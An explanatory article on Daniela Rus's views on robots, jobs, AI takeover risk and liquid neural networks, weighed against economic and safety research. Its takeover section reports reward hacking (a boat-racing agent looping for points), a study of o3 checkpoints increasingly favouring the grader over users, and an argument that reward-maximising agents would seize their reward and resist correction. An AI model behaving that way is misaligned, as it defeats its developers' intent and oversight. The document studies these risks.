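# Daniela Rus on robots, AI risk and responsible AI

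## Who is Daniela Rus, and what future with robots does she describe?

Daniela Rus is a Romanian-American computer scientist and roboticist. She directs the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded Liquid AI, a company that builds small artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers know her for robots in unusual shapes and materials, including soft robotic fish and a folding robot that a patient could swallow. In talks, interviews and books for a wider public, she argues that robots and AI are tools that extend human abilities. She thinks that fears of a machine takeover are exaggerated, and that engineering, education and law can manage the real dangers.

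### Career and business interests

Rus was born in Cluj-Napoca, grew up in communist Romania and came to the United States with her family. She earned a degree in computer science and mathematics at the University of Iowa in 1985. There she heard a lecture by John Hopcroft, a founder of theoretical computer science. As she recalled in Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), Hopcroft told the audience that the field had solved many of its founding problems and should turn to computation that interacts with the world. She followed him to Cornell University and finished a PhD under him in 1993 on dexterous manipulation, the problem of planning the small movements a robot hand makes to grip and turn an object. Her algorithms were too advanced for the robot hands of the time, according to Communications of the ACM, and she has worked on robots'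 bodies and programs together ever since.

A night at Cornell explains much of Rus's later caution about machines. She and other students spent it programming the department's industrial arm to cut a soft, round sponge cake for a professor's birthday. Someone then brought a square, hard ice-cream cake instead, and the arm flailed until the professor pressed the stop button. Rus told the story in Quanta Magazine's *Are Robots About to Level Up?* to show that the physical world is much more demanding than the digital one.

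Rus taught at Dartmouth College, won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2002, moved to MIT in 2004 and became director of CSAIL in 2012, a role that turned her from a specialist into a public spokeswoman. She gave a TED talk in 2024 and addressed a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva in July 2025, where she began by saying that people often ask her, as director, what AI will do to their lives and jobs. In 2026 she gave a long interview to NOVA, the American public-television science programme, and TIME magazine put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. She knows first-hand how robots work, but on wages and employment she relies on colleagues, chiefly the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson.

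She also has a commercial stake in the future she describes. Liquid AI has raised over $250 million, according to TIME's *Daniela Rus* (2026). She co-founded Themis AI, which estimates how far a model's outputs can be trusted; Venti Technologies, which automates trucks in ports and industrial yards; and The Routing Company, which sells software for shared transport. She has sat on the boards of Gartner, SymphonyAI and Symbotic, which makes warehouse robots. Her forecasts about the spread of robots are also forecasts about her own companies' markets, so they are worth checking, though her stake is no reason to dismiss them.

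### Robots, neural networks and physical AI

Rus defines a robot as a programmable mechanical device that can exert forces. It takes in information through sensors, computes a decision and acts on its surroundings. She divides every robot into a body (the frame, sensors, motors, computer and battery) and a brain (the software), and either can limit what the robot can do. For example, a box on wheels cannot climb stairs, however good its software is.

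Much of that software now consists of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, applies a little arithmetic and passes on the result. In training, the computer compares the network's answers on examples with the correct ones and repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the error. A network trained on enough labelled photographs can recognise a new brand of car. But as Rus explained in NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, it does so by comparing patterns of pixels, without understanding that people get into cars and drive to New York.

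Rus calls the combination of robotics and AI "physical AI", meaning AI that runs in machines that sense, move and act in the physical world. The term covers driverless cars but not chatbots. She thinks the field is young. At a recent demonstration, she asked a humanoid robot to water a plant, and it did so slowly but well. When she then asked it to water her friend, it reached for the watering can.

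Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This fear is behind one of the questions strangers most often ask Rus, when the robots will take over the world, and she answers "never".

### *The Heart and the Chip*

Her fullest statement for general readers is *The Heart and the Chip: Our Bright Future with Robots* (2024), which she wrote with the science writer Gregory Mone. Its three parts cover dreams of what robots could do, the reality of building them, and the responsibilities that follow. A shortened version of the introduction appeared as *Robots aren't magic, but they could give humans 'superpowers'*. In it, Rus compares robots to "very advanced hammers", neither good nor bad in themselves. The chip in the title stands for what machines contribute, which is speed, the processing of huge amounts of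 data, and exact repetition. The heart stands for what humans contribute, including wisdom, creativity, a better ability to handle the unforeseen, and the drive to care about anything.

Her favourite evidence for the partnership is a medical experiment that she has cited since at least Rus (2017), in *Remarks about AI*. In her account, trained people and a machine looked for cancer in images of lymph-node cells. The machine had an error rate of 7.5% and the humans 3.5%, but together they reached 0.5%. The figures match a 2016 study by Dayong Wang and colleagues, whose details weaken the lesson she draws. The "error rates" there are the shortfall from a perfect score on a measure of how reliably a reader ranks cancerous slides above healthy ones. The study used only one pathologist, and the researchers merged the pathologist's judgements with the program's scores afterwards, so it did not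 test how a doctor behaves when working with a machine.

Broader evidence is less encouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, all at MIT, pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The pairs tended to do better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger one, as in the lymph-node case, where the pathologist beat the program. They tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This suggests that if machines overtake people at a task, adding a human partner may make the result worse. Rus could fairly reply that she mostly wants people and machines to do different parts of a job, and that few of the experiments divided the work in advance.

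The book's swallowable robot is a strip of sausage casing folded like an accordion inside a pill of ice. The ice melts in the stomach, the robot unfolds, and a surgeon steers it from outside the body with a magnetic field to remove a swallowed battery or patch a wound. Rus told Quanta that her team had tested prototypes in simulated stomachs and was seeking approval for trials in living bodies. In the 2026 NOVA interview, she said that hospitals were not yet using it. The book also describes a smart glove that helps a stroke patient write again and a dustbin that takes itself out to the kerb.

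Rus also acknowledges dangers. In Rus and Mone's *Why Robots Are an Asset–Not a Threat–to Human Happiness*, a summary of the book, she describes three possible futures. In the first, engineers keep enlarging today's AI models, which nobody fully understands, and things turn out well. In the second, the same course leaves society dependent on a vast system that no one can explain or repair. She calls this her nightmare, rather than Hollywood's murderous machines. She wants the third future, in which machines are certified and explainable and people understand what they can do. She says this will take forethought about ethics, privacy and employment.

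Reviewers liked the engineering in Rus's book *The Heart and the Chip* (2024) more than its reassurances. Kirkus Reviews called the book authoritative but left open whether her "exuberant optimism" would prove justified. Rus describes herself in it as perhaps "an algorithm-infused utopian". Publishers Weekly found more speculation than science, and judged two of her remedies, renewable power for developers and a version of the Hippocratic oath, inadequate. The most favourable comments are on the web page of her publisher, W. W. Norton, which quotes one word from *Nature* ("Engaging") and a sentence by Valerie Thompson in *Science*, who wrote that Rus makes her case without minimising the serious concerns.

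The science writer Sam Kean disagreed with that last judgement. In The American Scholar's *Thought Experimenter*, he compared the chapters on her laboratory to a visit to Q's workshop in the James Bond films, then listed problems he thought she dismissed too easily. Philosophers ask whom a driverless car should hit if it must hit someone. Rus answers that better sensors will let the car brake in time, but Kean pointed out that she never mentions what happens if the sensors or brakes fail. He was delighted by the glove for stroke patients but appalled by her suggestion that a similar glove might guide children's hands as they learn to write, because he sees the struggle as part of learning. She also prefers the part of the Icarus myth in which Daedalus builds the wings to Icarus's fall. The habit Kean criticizes also appears in her treatment of work, where she is quicker to describe the gains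 than the losses.

### The case on jobs

"AI does not automate professions. AI automates tasks", Rus said in a Geneva speech published in Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025). In her view, most jobs combine different tasks. Machines can take over data handling and predictable physical work, while humans keep the tasks that involve expert judgement, managing people or unpredictable physical work. Her 2017 examples were teachers, who would no longer do the marking and would have more time for pupils, and lawyers, who would hand over document review but still counsel clients and persuade judges.

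She develops the point in *The Mind's Mirror*, her other 2024 book with Mone, in a passage that Fast Company Middle East reprinted as *How to know if AI will steal your job*. An interior designer could leave measuring, sourcing furniture and drawing up layouts to software, while still earning the client's trust and coming up with the original idea. Rus sorts tasks using criteria from a 2017 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell. A task suits machine learning if it comes with plenty of data and a clear goal, and suits it badly if it calls for common sense, dexterity or an explanation of each decision. She concludes that plumbers and electricians need not worry about AI taking their jobs.

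The distinction is sound, but it proves less than she wants. If software does half the work of each of a firm's ten paralegals, the profession still exists, but the firm can dismiss five of them. Whether it does depends on how much more legal work clients buy once the price falls, and on who keeps the savings. In the same passage, Rus asks whether productive workers will earn more or whether companies will cut staff and take the profit, but she doesn't answer.

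Her taxi example shows how much depends on that question. Slides by Rus (2018) describe a city where about 14,000 taxis serve some 400,000 requests a day. With a ride-sharing algorithm, 3,000 four-seat cars could meet 98% of the demand, with an average wait of 2.8 minutes. Rus gives two possible outcomes: the same shifts for fewer drivers, or shorter shifts for the same drivers on the same income. Taken literally, the second means that each driver works about a fifth of the present hours for the present pay. Fleet owners, regulators or a union would have to arrange that, because nothing in the algorithm does.

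In Geneva, Rus offered an analogy from medicine. When the United States ran short of doctors, it created the nurse practitioner, who handles routine complaints without a physician's long training. She imagines AI itself filling a similar role by taking on clear, well-defined work. The analogy could support a different hope, that AI might help people with less training do more skilled work, as the new post did for nurses. The American case also began with a shortage, so nurse practitioners threatened few doctors' livelihoods.

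Rus argues from history that new technology creates work nobody foresaw. In *Rise of the robots* (Rus, 2018), she wrote that farming fell from 40% of American employment in 1900 to 2%, and that many of the displaced workers found other occupations. Her book with Mone adds that computers eliminated 3.5 million jobs between 1980 and 2015 and created 19 million. She also cites research led by Autor, which found that 60% of today's workers hold jobs that did not exist in 1940. But Autor and his co-authors also found that automation has eroded the demand for labour faster since about 1980, while the kind of invention that creates new work has not sped up to match. Kean asks whether the 19 million new jobs were good ones. Rus had already raised the same worry, telling Futurism that her concern was "whether we will have enough good jobs".

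Rus also argues from demography. She told the Geneva audience that population growth is at its slowest since the Industrial Revolution, so "we will run out of workers before we run out of jobs". Ageing does encourage the use of robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economists whose work otherwise challenges her argument, found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopt more of them. But the shortages she described to Communications of the ACM are in elder care and in dangerous or repetitive work. Much of this work is physical, and she says robots are still clumsy at it. Today's AI is strongest at desk work, where an ageing population leaves no comparable shortage.

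Rus expects the slow pace of automation to soften its effects. Thompson calculated that a small bakery with six bakers would gain about $14,000 a year from an AI system that inspects loaves, but installing it might cost more than $1.7 million and upkeep nearly $250,000 a year. With figures like these, automation takes decades, though Rus notes that it would speed up if costs fell quickly. The bakery needs a purpose-built camera system, while an office that wants help with letters or code can rent a general model by the month, so the calculation is very different for jobs that language models affect.

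### What economists have measured

The best-known study of industrial robots contradicts her claim that every new technology expands the job market. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. Some zones had many workers in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as car-making, and others had few. Because a local slump might change both employment and robot purchases, they measured each industry's exposure by its robot adoption in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added roughly that many robots over the period, which implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs.

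Rus could answer that this is a small number in an economy with well over 100 million workers, and that other countries fared better. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues ran a similar comparison across German regions and found no overall loss of jobs, because new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. But German firms mostly kept their existing staff and hired fewer young people.

Early evidence on generative AI points the same way. Brynjolfsson, whose criteria Rus uses, published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025 with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records for millions of American workers up to July 2025 to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, even in comparisons within the same firm. Older workers in the same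 occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to replace work, while employment held up where they use it to assist, which fits Rus's belief that the choice of use matters.

Other findings are more compatible with her view. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Up to 2024, they found average effects near zero and could rule out any above 1%. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, a company that sells AI models, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, with tentative signs of slower hiring of the young. She could add that interest rates rose in 2022 and that technology firms had over-hired during the pandemic. The within-firm comparison partly addresses that objection, because a shock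 to a whole firm should affect its older staff too, but firms short of money may just stop recruiting beginners.

The evidence does not show mass unemployment, so she has been right about that so far, but it does show a weakness in her advice. In 2017 and 2018 she cited a Kentucky company that taught former coal miners to write software as a model for retraining, though she admitted that it was small and that such schemes had uncertain results. She also wanted a safety net for displaced workers. When NOVA's host, whose son was finishing a computer science degree, asked her about jobs in 2026, she said that people were unlikely to lose their jobs to an AI but might lose them to someone who used AI better. Yet in the American payroll data, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Beginners in most professions are paid to do the routine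 tasks that she expects machines to take over, and doing those tasks also helps them develop the judgement that she expects to keep them employed. In Geneva she named the "erosion of expertise" among AI's medium-term risks, but she has yet to say who will train experts once the routine work is gone.

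## Why does she think AI will not take over, and do her reasons hold?

Rus has dismissed the idea of a machine takeover since at least 2017, but she has changed which reasons she emphasizes. At first she relied mostly on what machines could not do. As they became able to do more, she put more stress on the claims that AI is only a tool and that the danger comes from people who misuse it.

### From "decades away" to "never"

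In her 2017 remarks, Rus argued that AI was not the beginning of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. She distinguished narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, from general AI, which would match or exceed people across a broad range of mental work. Her example of narrow AI was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It played superbly, but on a larger board it "wouldn't know what to do", and it could not play chess or poker. She said that nobody knew how to get from narrow to general AI, and that experts generally thought any need to worry was decades away. She also said that the worst case could not happen overnight, so researchers should agree on benchmarks for when to worry, and people could then "hit the brakes" in time.

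A year later, in the *Financial Times*, Rus wrote that she could say "with confidence" that fears of an AI apocalypse were "hugely inflated". She quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, her MIT colleague, who likes to say that being for or against AI is like being for or against fire.

Tegmark drew a different lesson from the comparison. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In March 2023 its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose work on automation Rus uses. It is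 unclear whether Rus signed either document. Her name isn't among the fifty signatories the center displays first, but the full list is much longer.

Her answer of "never" comes from *The Heart and the Chip*. Her other book of 2024, *The Mind's Mirror* (Rus and Mone, 2024), came out that August and says more about the dangers of AI. It begins with the powers AI offers and ends with a part called "Stewardship", which has chapters on "the dark side of superpowers", technical challenges, societal challenges and jobs. Michael Groen, in *Navigating the Perils and Promise of AI*, picked out deepfakes, false narratives, biased data, breaches of personal data and hacking as the book's main worries. Groen, a retired Marine general who ran the US Defense Department's AI centre, thought many of the dangers on its long list were speculative, or that the industry would learn to manage them. Two trade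 reviews were also favourable. Publishers Weekly, in *The Mind's Mirror* (2024), welcomed a "refreshing corrective to AI doomsaying", and Kirkus Reviews, in *The Mind's Mirror*, said the book had something for sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

In a passage of the book reprinted by Fast Company Middle East, Rus and Mone call AI's destructive potential "alarming" and note that some experts believe it "may threaten our dominance as a species". They then observe that humans naturally fear anything as clever as themselves, and suggest that much of the public's fear is really about money, before turning to employment. In this passage, they explain the fear but do not examine the experts' reasons for it.

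In Geneva in July 2025, Rus sorted the risks of AI by when she expects them, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. Privacy breaches, misinformation and cyber-attacks are already here. In the medium term, she is unsure what will happen to jobs and human expertise. In the long term, she fears large effects on the climate and a "loss of human agency", but she did not list extinction among the risks.

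She didn't define loss of agency. She may mean that people will rely on machines until they stop deciding things for themselves, or that humanity could lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the first could lead to the second. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. If machines supply the work, that pressure weakens, and people could lose their influence without any machine rebelling. This is close to Rus's own nightmare of dependence on AI that no one understands. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, she already accepts one route to existential risk, though she doesn't call it that.

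### The limits of machines

Both early texts list the same deficiencies. AI fell far short of people in perception, reasoning, communication and creativity. It had no social intelligence and could not "put together unfamiliar combinations of ideas". She wrote that these limits would keep it from out-thinking humanity.

The list was a mostly fair description of AI in 2018. The problem is that Rus used it as a forecast. Her AlphaGo example was the first part to become outdated. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used one learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, although it still needed separate training for each.

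Mathematics has since provided a harder test of the claim about unfamiliar ideas. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

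The second result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. According to the conjecture, if a set of polynomial formulas turns each point in space into another point, and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can always undo them. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

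These results are also hard to reconcile with a later version of Rus's claim. In *The Mind's Mirror*, she and Mone say that an AI's interior designs will be "the average of the world's knowledge, not something new and fresh", but an average of what mathematicians already knew would not have included that counterexample.

Rus can still partly defend her view. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, so a program can try many ideas and find out clearly whether each one works, which is rarely possible when running a company or calming a frightened patient. The results also don't measure social intelligence or skill in the physical world, which is her area of expertise and where robots remain clumsy. But it isn't obvious that an AI would need every human talent to take over. A system that was excellent at research, programming and persuasion could still be dangerous even if it was very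 bad at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

Her own language has changed too. She now says AI gives people the "superpowers" of speed, knowledge, insight, creativity, foresight, mastery and empathy. Two of these, creativity and empathy, are close to qualities she said in 2018 that machines lacked. She would probably answer that the power belongs to the person using the tool. In Geneva she gave the example of Refik Anadol, an artist who trained a model on 200,000 works from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and treats AI as a collaborator. But then her case against takeover depends on people staying in charge, which is the point in dispute.

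She is also frank about how much the technology has surprised her. In May 2026 she told Automated about a talk at MIT in March 2023, in which the computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck showed what GPT-4 could do. She said its programming, language and reasoning were "absolutely stunning", and she called today's agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out whole projects, "unbelievable". Rus and the campaigners for a pause were impressed by the same work but drew opposite conclusions from it. The pause letter, which appeared in the same month as the talk, cites Bubeck's paper on GPT-4, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, to support its claim that machines were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

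Since then she has pointed to a different limit. Today's models learn statistical patterns, and she told NOVA in 2026 that they have a ceiling because nobody builds physics or the constraints of the real world into them. She adds that making them larger brings diminishing returns. Even if she is right, a ceiling on one method protects humanity only if nobody finds a better method, and Rus spends much of her working life looking for one. Her laboratory is trying to give machines an understanding of physics, common sense and the ability to keep learning after training. If she succeeds, she will have removed some of the limits she once offered as reassurance.

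### Is AI only a tool?

When the host of NOVA asked whether ever more capable machines were dangerous, Rus said of robots and AI, "They are what we choose to do with them." She said much the same in 2017, and her 2024 book makes the same point with the phrase "advanced hammers". She is claiming that AI has no built-in moral character, which few of her critics would dispute, and that what AI does depends on what people choose. Her confidence that AI will not take over is justified only if the second claim is true.

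This is true of hammers but less clearly true of a system that learns by trial and error, and Rus's own explanation of that process, called reinforcement learning, to NOVA shows why. She asked the host to imagine a car on a racetrack that starts with no information about how to drive. It tries steering and accelerating in different ways, gains or loses points, and gradually settles on whatever scores best. The engineers choose how to award the points but don't choose the behaviour directly, so the behaviour that scores best may not be the one they wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, while crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% higher than human players without ever finishing the race.

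In Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it from flooding the house. According to Sam Kean's review in The American Scholar, Rus called the broom's continuing to work while Mickey slept "more of a programming glitch than a real concern". Kean thought she had missed the point entirely. A programming glitch in a powerful machine that nobody can switch off is a real concern, even if the machine has no intent to harm anyone.

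The boat's error was visible, but researchers worry more about a system that behaves well in training for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, tried to detect this in a July 2026 experiment, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, a grader scores its answers, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. It is hard to distinguish the two with ordinary tests, because a good answer usually does both.

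To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which side its behaviour favoured. Later versions favoured the grader more, so more training of this kind had strengthened the tendency to pursue a high score, even against the wishes of users or developers.

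This result counts against the idea that a trained system's aims are simply those its makers or users choose. But it is some way from a takeover, because the researchers planted the conflict themselves, released models do get safety training, and a leaning towards the grader is not a plan to seize anything.

The argument that this could lead to catastrophe concerns much more capable systems. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made it in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), which the pause letter cites. They argue that an agent that has learned to maximise its reward would do best by taking control of whatever delivers the reward, and then preventing people from taking that control back. Their conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans far ahead and that people cannot easily outmanoeuvre it. Rus could challenge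 any of these. She could say, for instance, that engineers will notice such tendencies early and train them away. That would be a serious reply, but it would rest on a prediction about engineering, which comparing AI to a hammer does not support.

### Supervillains

Rus has stronger evidence when she talks about misuse, because most of her examples have already happened. In Geneva she called the people behind it "super villains". Someone tricked a chatbot into agreeing to sell an expensive car for $1. An influence campaign called Operation Overload used free AI tools to make deepfake videos and invent people. Fraudsters impersonated a company's chief executive on a live video call and persuaded an employee to transfer millions of dollars. The last case resembles a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that lost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million, although there the criminals posed as the chief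 financial officer.

Physical AI adds other ways to cause harm. She told NOVA that a villain with access to a car's Wi-Fi could swap its controls, so that a driver who tried to brake would turn right instead. She said researchers had already demonstrated attacks of this kind.

Most of the bad actors she describes want money or influence, but her own premise that the same tools serve good and bad ends implies more serious dangers. One of her favourite examples of AI's benefits is a project that found candidate drugs for a deadly cancer in about 30 days. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and other drug designers reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that they had set their software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be deadlier. The team made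 none of them, and making them is the hard part. Still, a small group with a better version of such a tool could kill a great many people. Misuse is therefore one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so Rus cannot present it as something to worry about instead of catastrophe.

Nor does the existence of human villains make the machines themselves safe. Banks guard against robbers and also against errors in their own software.

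### How confident can anyone be?

Some specialists are far less confident than Rus. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In September 2026 he put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He also judged current models to be low-risk, because his fear concerns systems that do not exist yet. His figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases.

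Many AI researchers take the risk seriously, though. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The typical forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Rus was therefore reasonable to say in 2017 that experts expected general AI to take decades, but many of them reject her further claim that nobody needed to worry in the meantime.

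She has better allies in Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who published the essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on raw capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the mathematical results. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They consider making society more resilient the most neglected defence.

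Much of this agrees with Rus, who also relies on institutions and an educated public. But the argument Kapoor and his colleagues make does not depend on machines remaining uncreative, and they do not say "never". Rus has already had to change her position, whereas theirs would still hold after another year of surprising laboratory results.

The precaution she proposed in 2017, that people could hit the brakes if AI reached certain benchmarks, has also become harder to rely on. A year later she wrote that she did not believe people could, or should, stop the advance of technology. In Geneva she said that AI was moving faster than governments could make rules for it, and that her idea of stewardship was "not about slowing innovation". She did not specify the benchmarks in her 2017 remarks. The ability to combine unfamiliar ideas would have been a natural choice, since she gave its absence as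 a reason not to worry, and AI has now met that benchmark in mathematics.

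## Do liquid neural networks deliver the small, understandable AI she promises?

Rus proposes the liquid neural network as a better kind of AI. It is a small network loosely modelled on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. The network's units follow differential equations and respond at a speed that depends on the input. Rus told NOVA in 2026 that networks inspired by the worm are far smaller and use much less energy than transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, and that they keep learning after training. Her colleagues say that people can also follow how these networks reach a decision, which would be a step towards the explainable machines she wants. Experiments support some of these claims for small controllers that steer a car or a drone, but offer little support for them in the language models her company sells, which work differently.

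### How a liquid unit works

An ordinary unit in a neural network passes on its result at once. A liquid unit also has a state, a number x that rises and falls over time, like the voltage across a nerve cell. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020), which Rus co-wrote, starts from a simple equation, dx/dt = −x/τ + S. Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, τ is a fixed length of time, and S is the incoming signal. With no signal, x decays towards zero, and about 37% of it remains after a time τ.

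They then set S = f(A − x), so that the signal pulls x towards a fixed value A. The strength of the pull is f, which a small neural network calculates from the current input and the units' current states. Substituting this into the first equation and collecting the terms in x gives the liquid equation:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f]x + fA

The bracket is the rate at which x approaches its resting level. The time constant is one divided by that rate, or 1/(1/τ + f), which simplifies to τ/(1 + τf). If τ is 1 second and f is 0, the time constant is 1 second. If f rises to 4, the time constant falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2 seconds, so the unit reacts five times as fast. Setting dx/dt to zero and solving for x shows that the resting level also moves, from zero to 0.8A. So f controls both the resting level and how quickly x approaches it.

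Hasani and his colleagues proved that the time constant stays between fixed limits and that x stays within a range set by A, however large the input becomes. This helps in a robot because a faulty sensor cannot make a unit's state grow without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will do the right thing.

They also tested the networks on seven prediction tasks against four other designs, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design from the 1990s. An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning that it has loops through which its earlier states affect its later ones. The liquid network had the best results on four tasks. In forecasting traffic, its error was 0.099, against 0.169 for the next best. But in detecting whether a room was occupied, it scored 94.63% against 94.54%, a smaller gap than the variation between runs. The researchers warned that their networks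 needed more time and memory than simpler ones, and were not an obvious choice for learning connections between distant parts of a sequence. That is a serious handicap for language, where a word may depend on something several pages back.

Part of the computing time went to approximating the equation in many small steps. In 2022 Hasani and colleagues published a closed-form version, which estimates the result in one calculation. *MTLiquid* (2026), a study of health monitoring, explains that this shortcut assumes the input stays constant between readings. The unit now blends two candidate values, and f controls how fast the blend shifts from one to the other. *Pulse-Driven Neural Architecture* (2026) reports a speedup of about 20 times.

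The shortcut also makes liquid units look less unusual. When a network works in separate steps, f no longer acts as a true time constant, and *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) instead treats it as an adaptive gate. Like the gates in LSTMs, it is learned and controls how much of each signal gets through.

### Nineteen neurons and a camera

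Rus's best-known figure comes from a 2020 paper, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, in which Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained a system to keep a car in its lane. They used many hours of video of people driving around Boston and records of how they steered. A convolutional network, which scans images for visual patterns, reduced each camera frame to 32 numbers. Nineteen liquid neurons, joined by 253 connections, then turned those numbers into a steering command.

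The team tested the system in a real car and added noise to the camera images. The LSTM had the best score on recorded driving but steered badly when the images were noisy, while the liquid controller still steered well. Recorded driving is a poor test because the network's mistakes don't change the images it receives next, as they do on the road.

Comparing the liquid network with a conventional one trained for the same job, Rus told NOVA, "So 19 neurons versus 100,000". Her figure of 19 leaves out the network that processes images. According to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement from one of the institutes involved, the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Rus says the liquid network has "a couple thousand". If both figures are right, about 97% of those parameters are in an ordinary image network.

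Comparing whole systems is fairer, and the saving is still large. Synced (2020), a trade publication, reported that the complete liquid system was 63 times smaller than the leading convolutional network, with similar errors in training and testing. But Rus told NOVA that the larger rival was a kind of transformer, whereas the team's driving tests compared the liquid controller with a convolutional network and two recurrent ones. The task was also narrow. Rus told Automated in May 2026 that "it's not so difficult to get a car to steer on an empty road" and that the hard part is coping with bad weather and people who break the rules.

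### Drones in unfamiliar places

A later paper, *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023), tested whether liquid networks could cope with places they had not seen. A human pilot flew a drone towards objects in a wood in summer, autumn and winter, and the researchers trained six networks to imitate the pilot from camera images alone. They put the same design of image network in front of each, so any difference would come mainly from the part that made the decisions.

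They then placed the drone about 10 metres from a red camping chair and let each network fly it 40 times in each of four places, without further training. A flight succeeded if the drone came within two metres and kept the chair in the centre of its view for ten seconds. The last setting, a brick patio, had other chairs as decoys, some of them red. The results for the two liquid networks and their strongest rival were:

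| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Lawn | Patio with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form liquid | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Original liquid | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The closed-form network's lead on the lawn and patio is too large to be due to chance. It also reached the chair in nine out of ten attempts from 20 metres, twice the training distance, while the LSTM failed every time. From 30 metres, the closed-form network succeeded in only two out of ten. The original liquid network, the type that steered the car, did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn, so the result does not support the researchers' claim that such robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks".

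Again, none of the six networks was a transformer. Chahine and his colleagues acknowledged that very large models also adapt impressively to new situations, but said these models need too much computing power for a drone. Their claim is therefore narrower than Rus's. They showed that a liquid network can beat other small networks at finding a chair, but not how it would compare with a large model.

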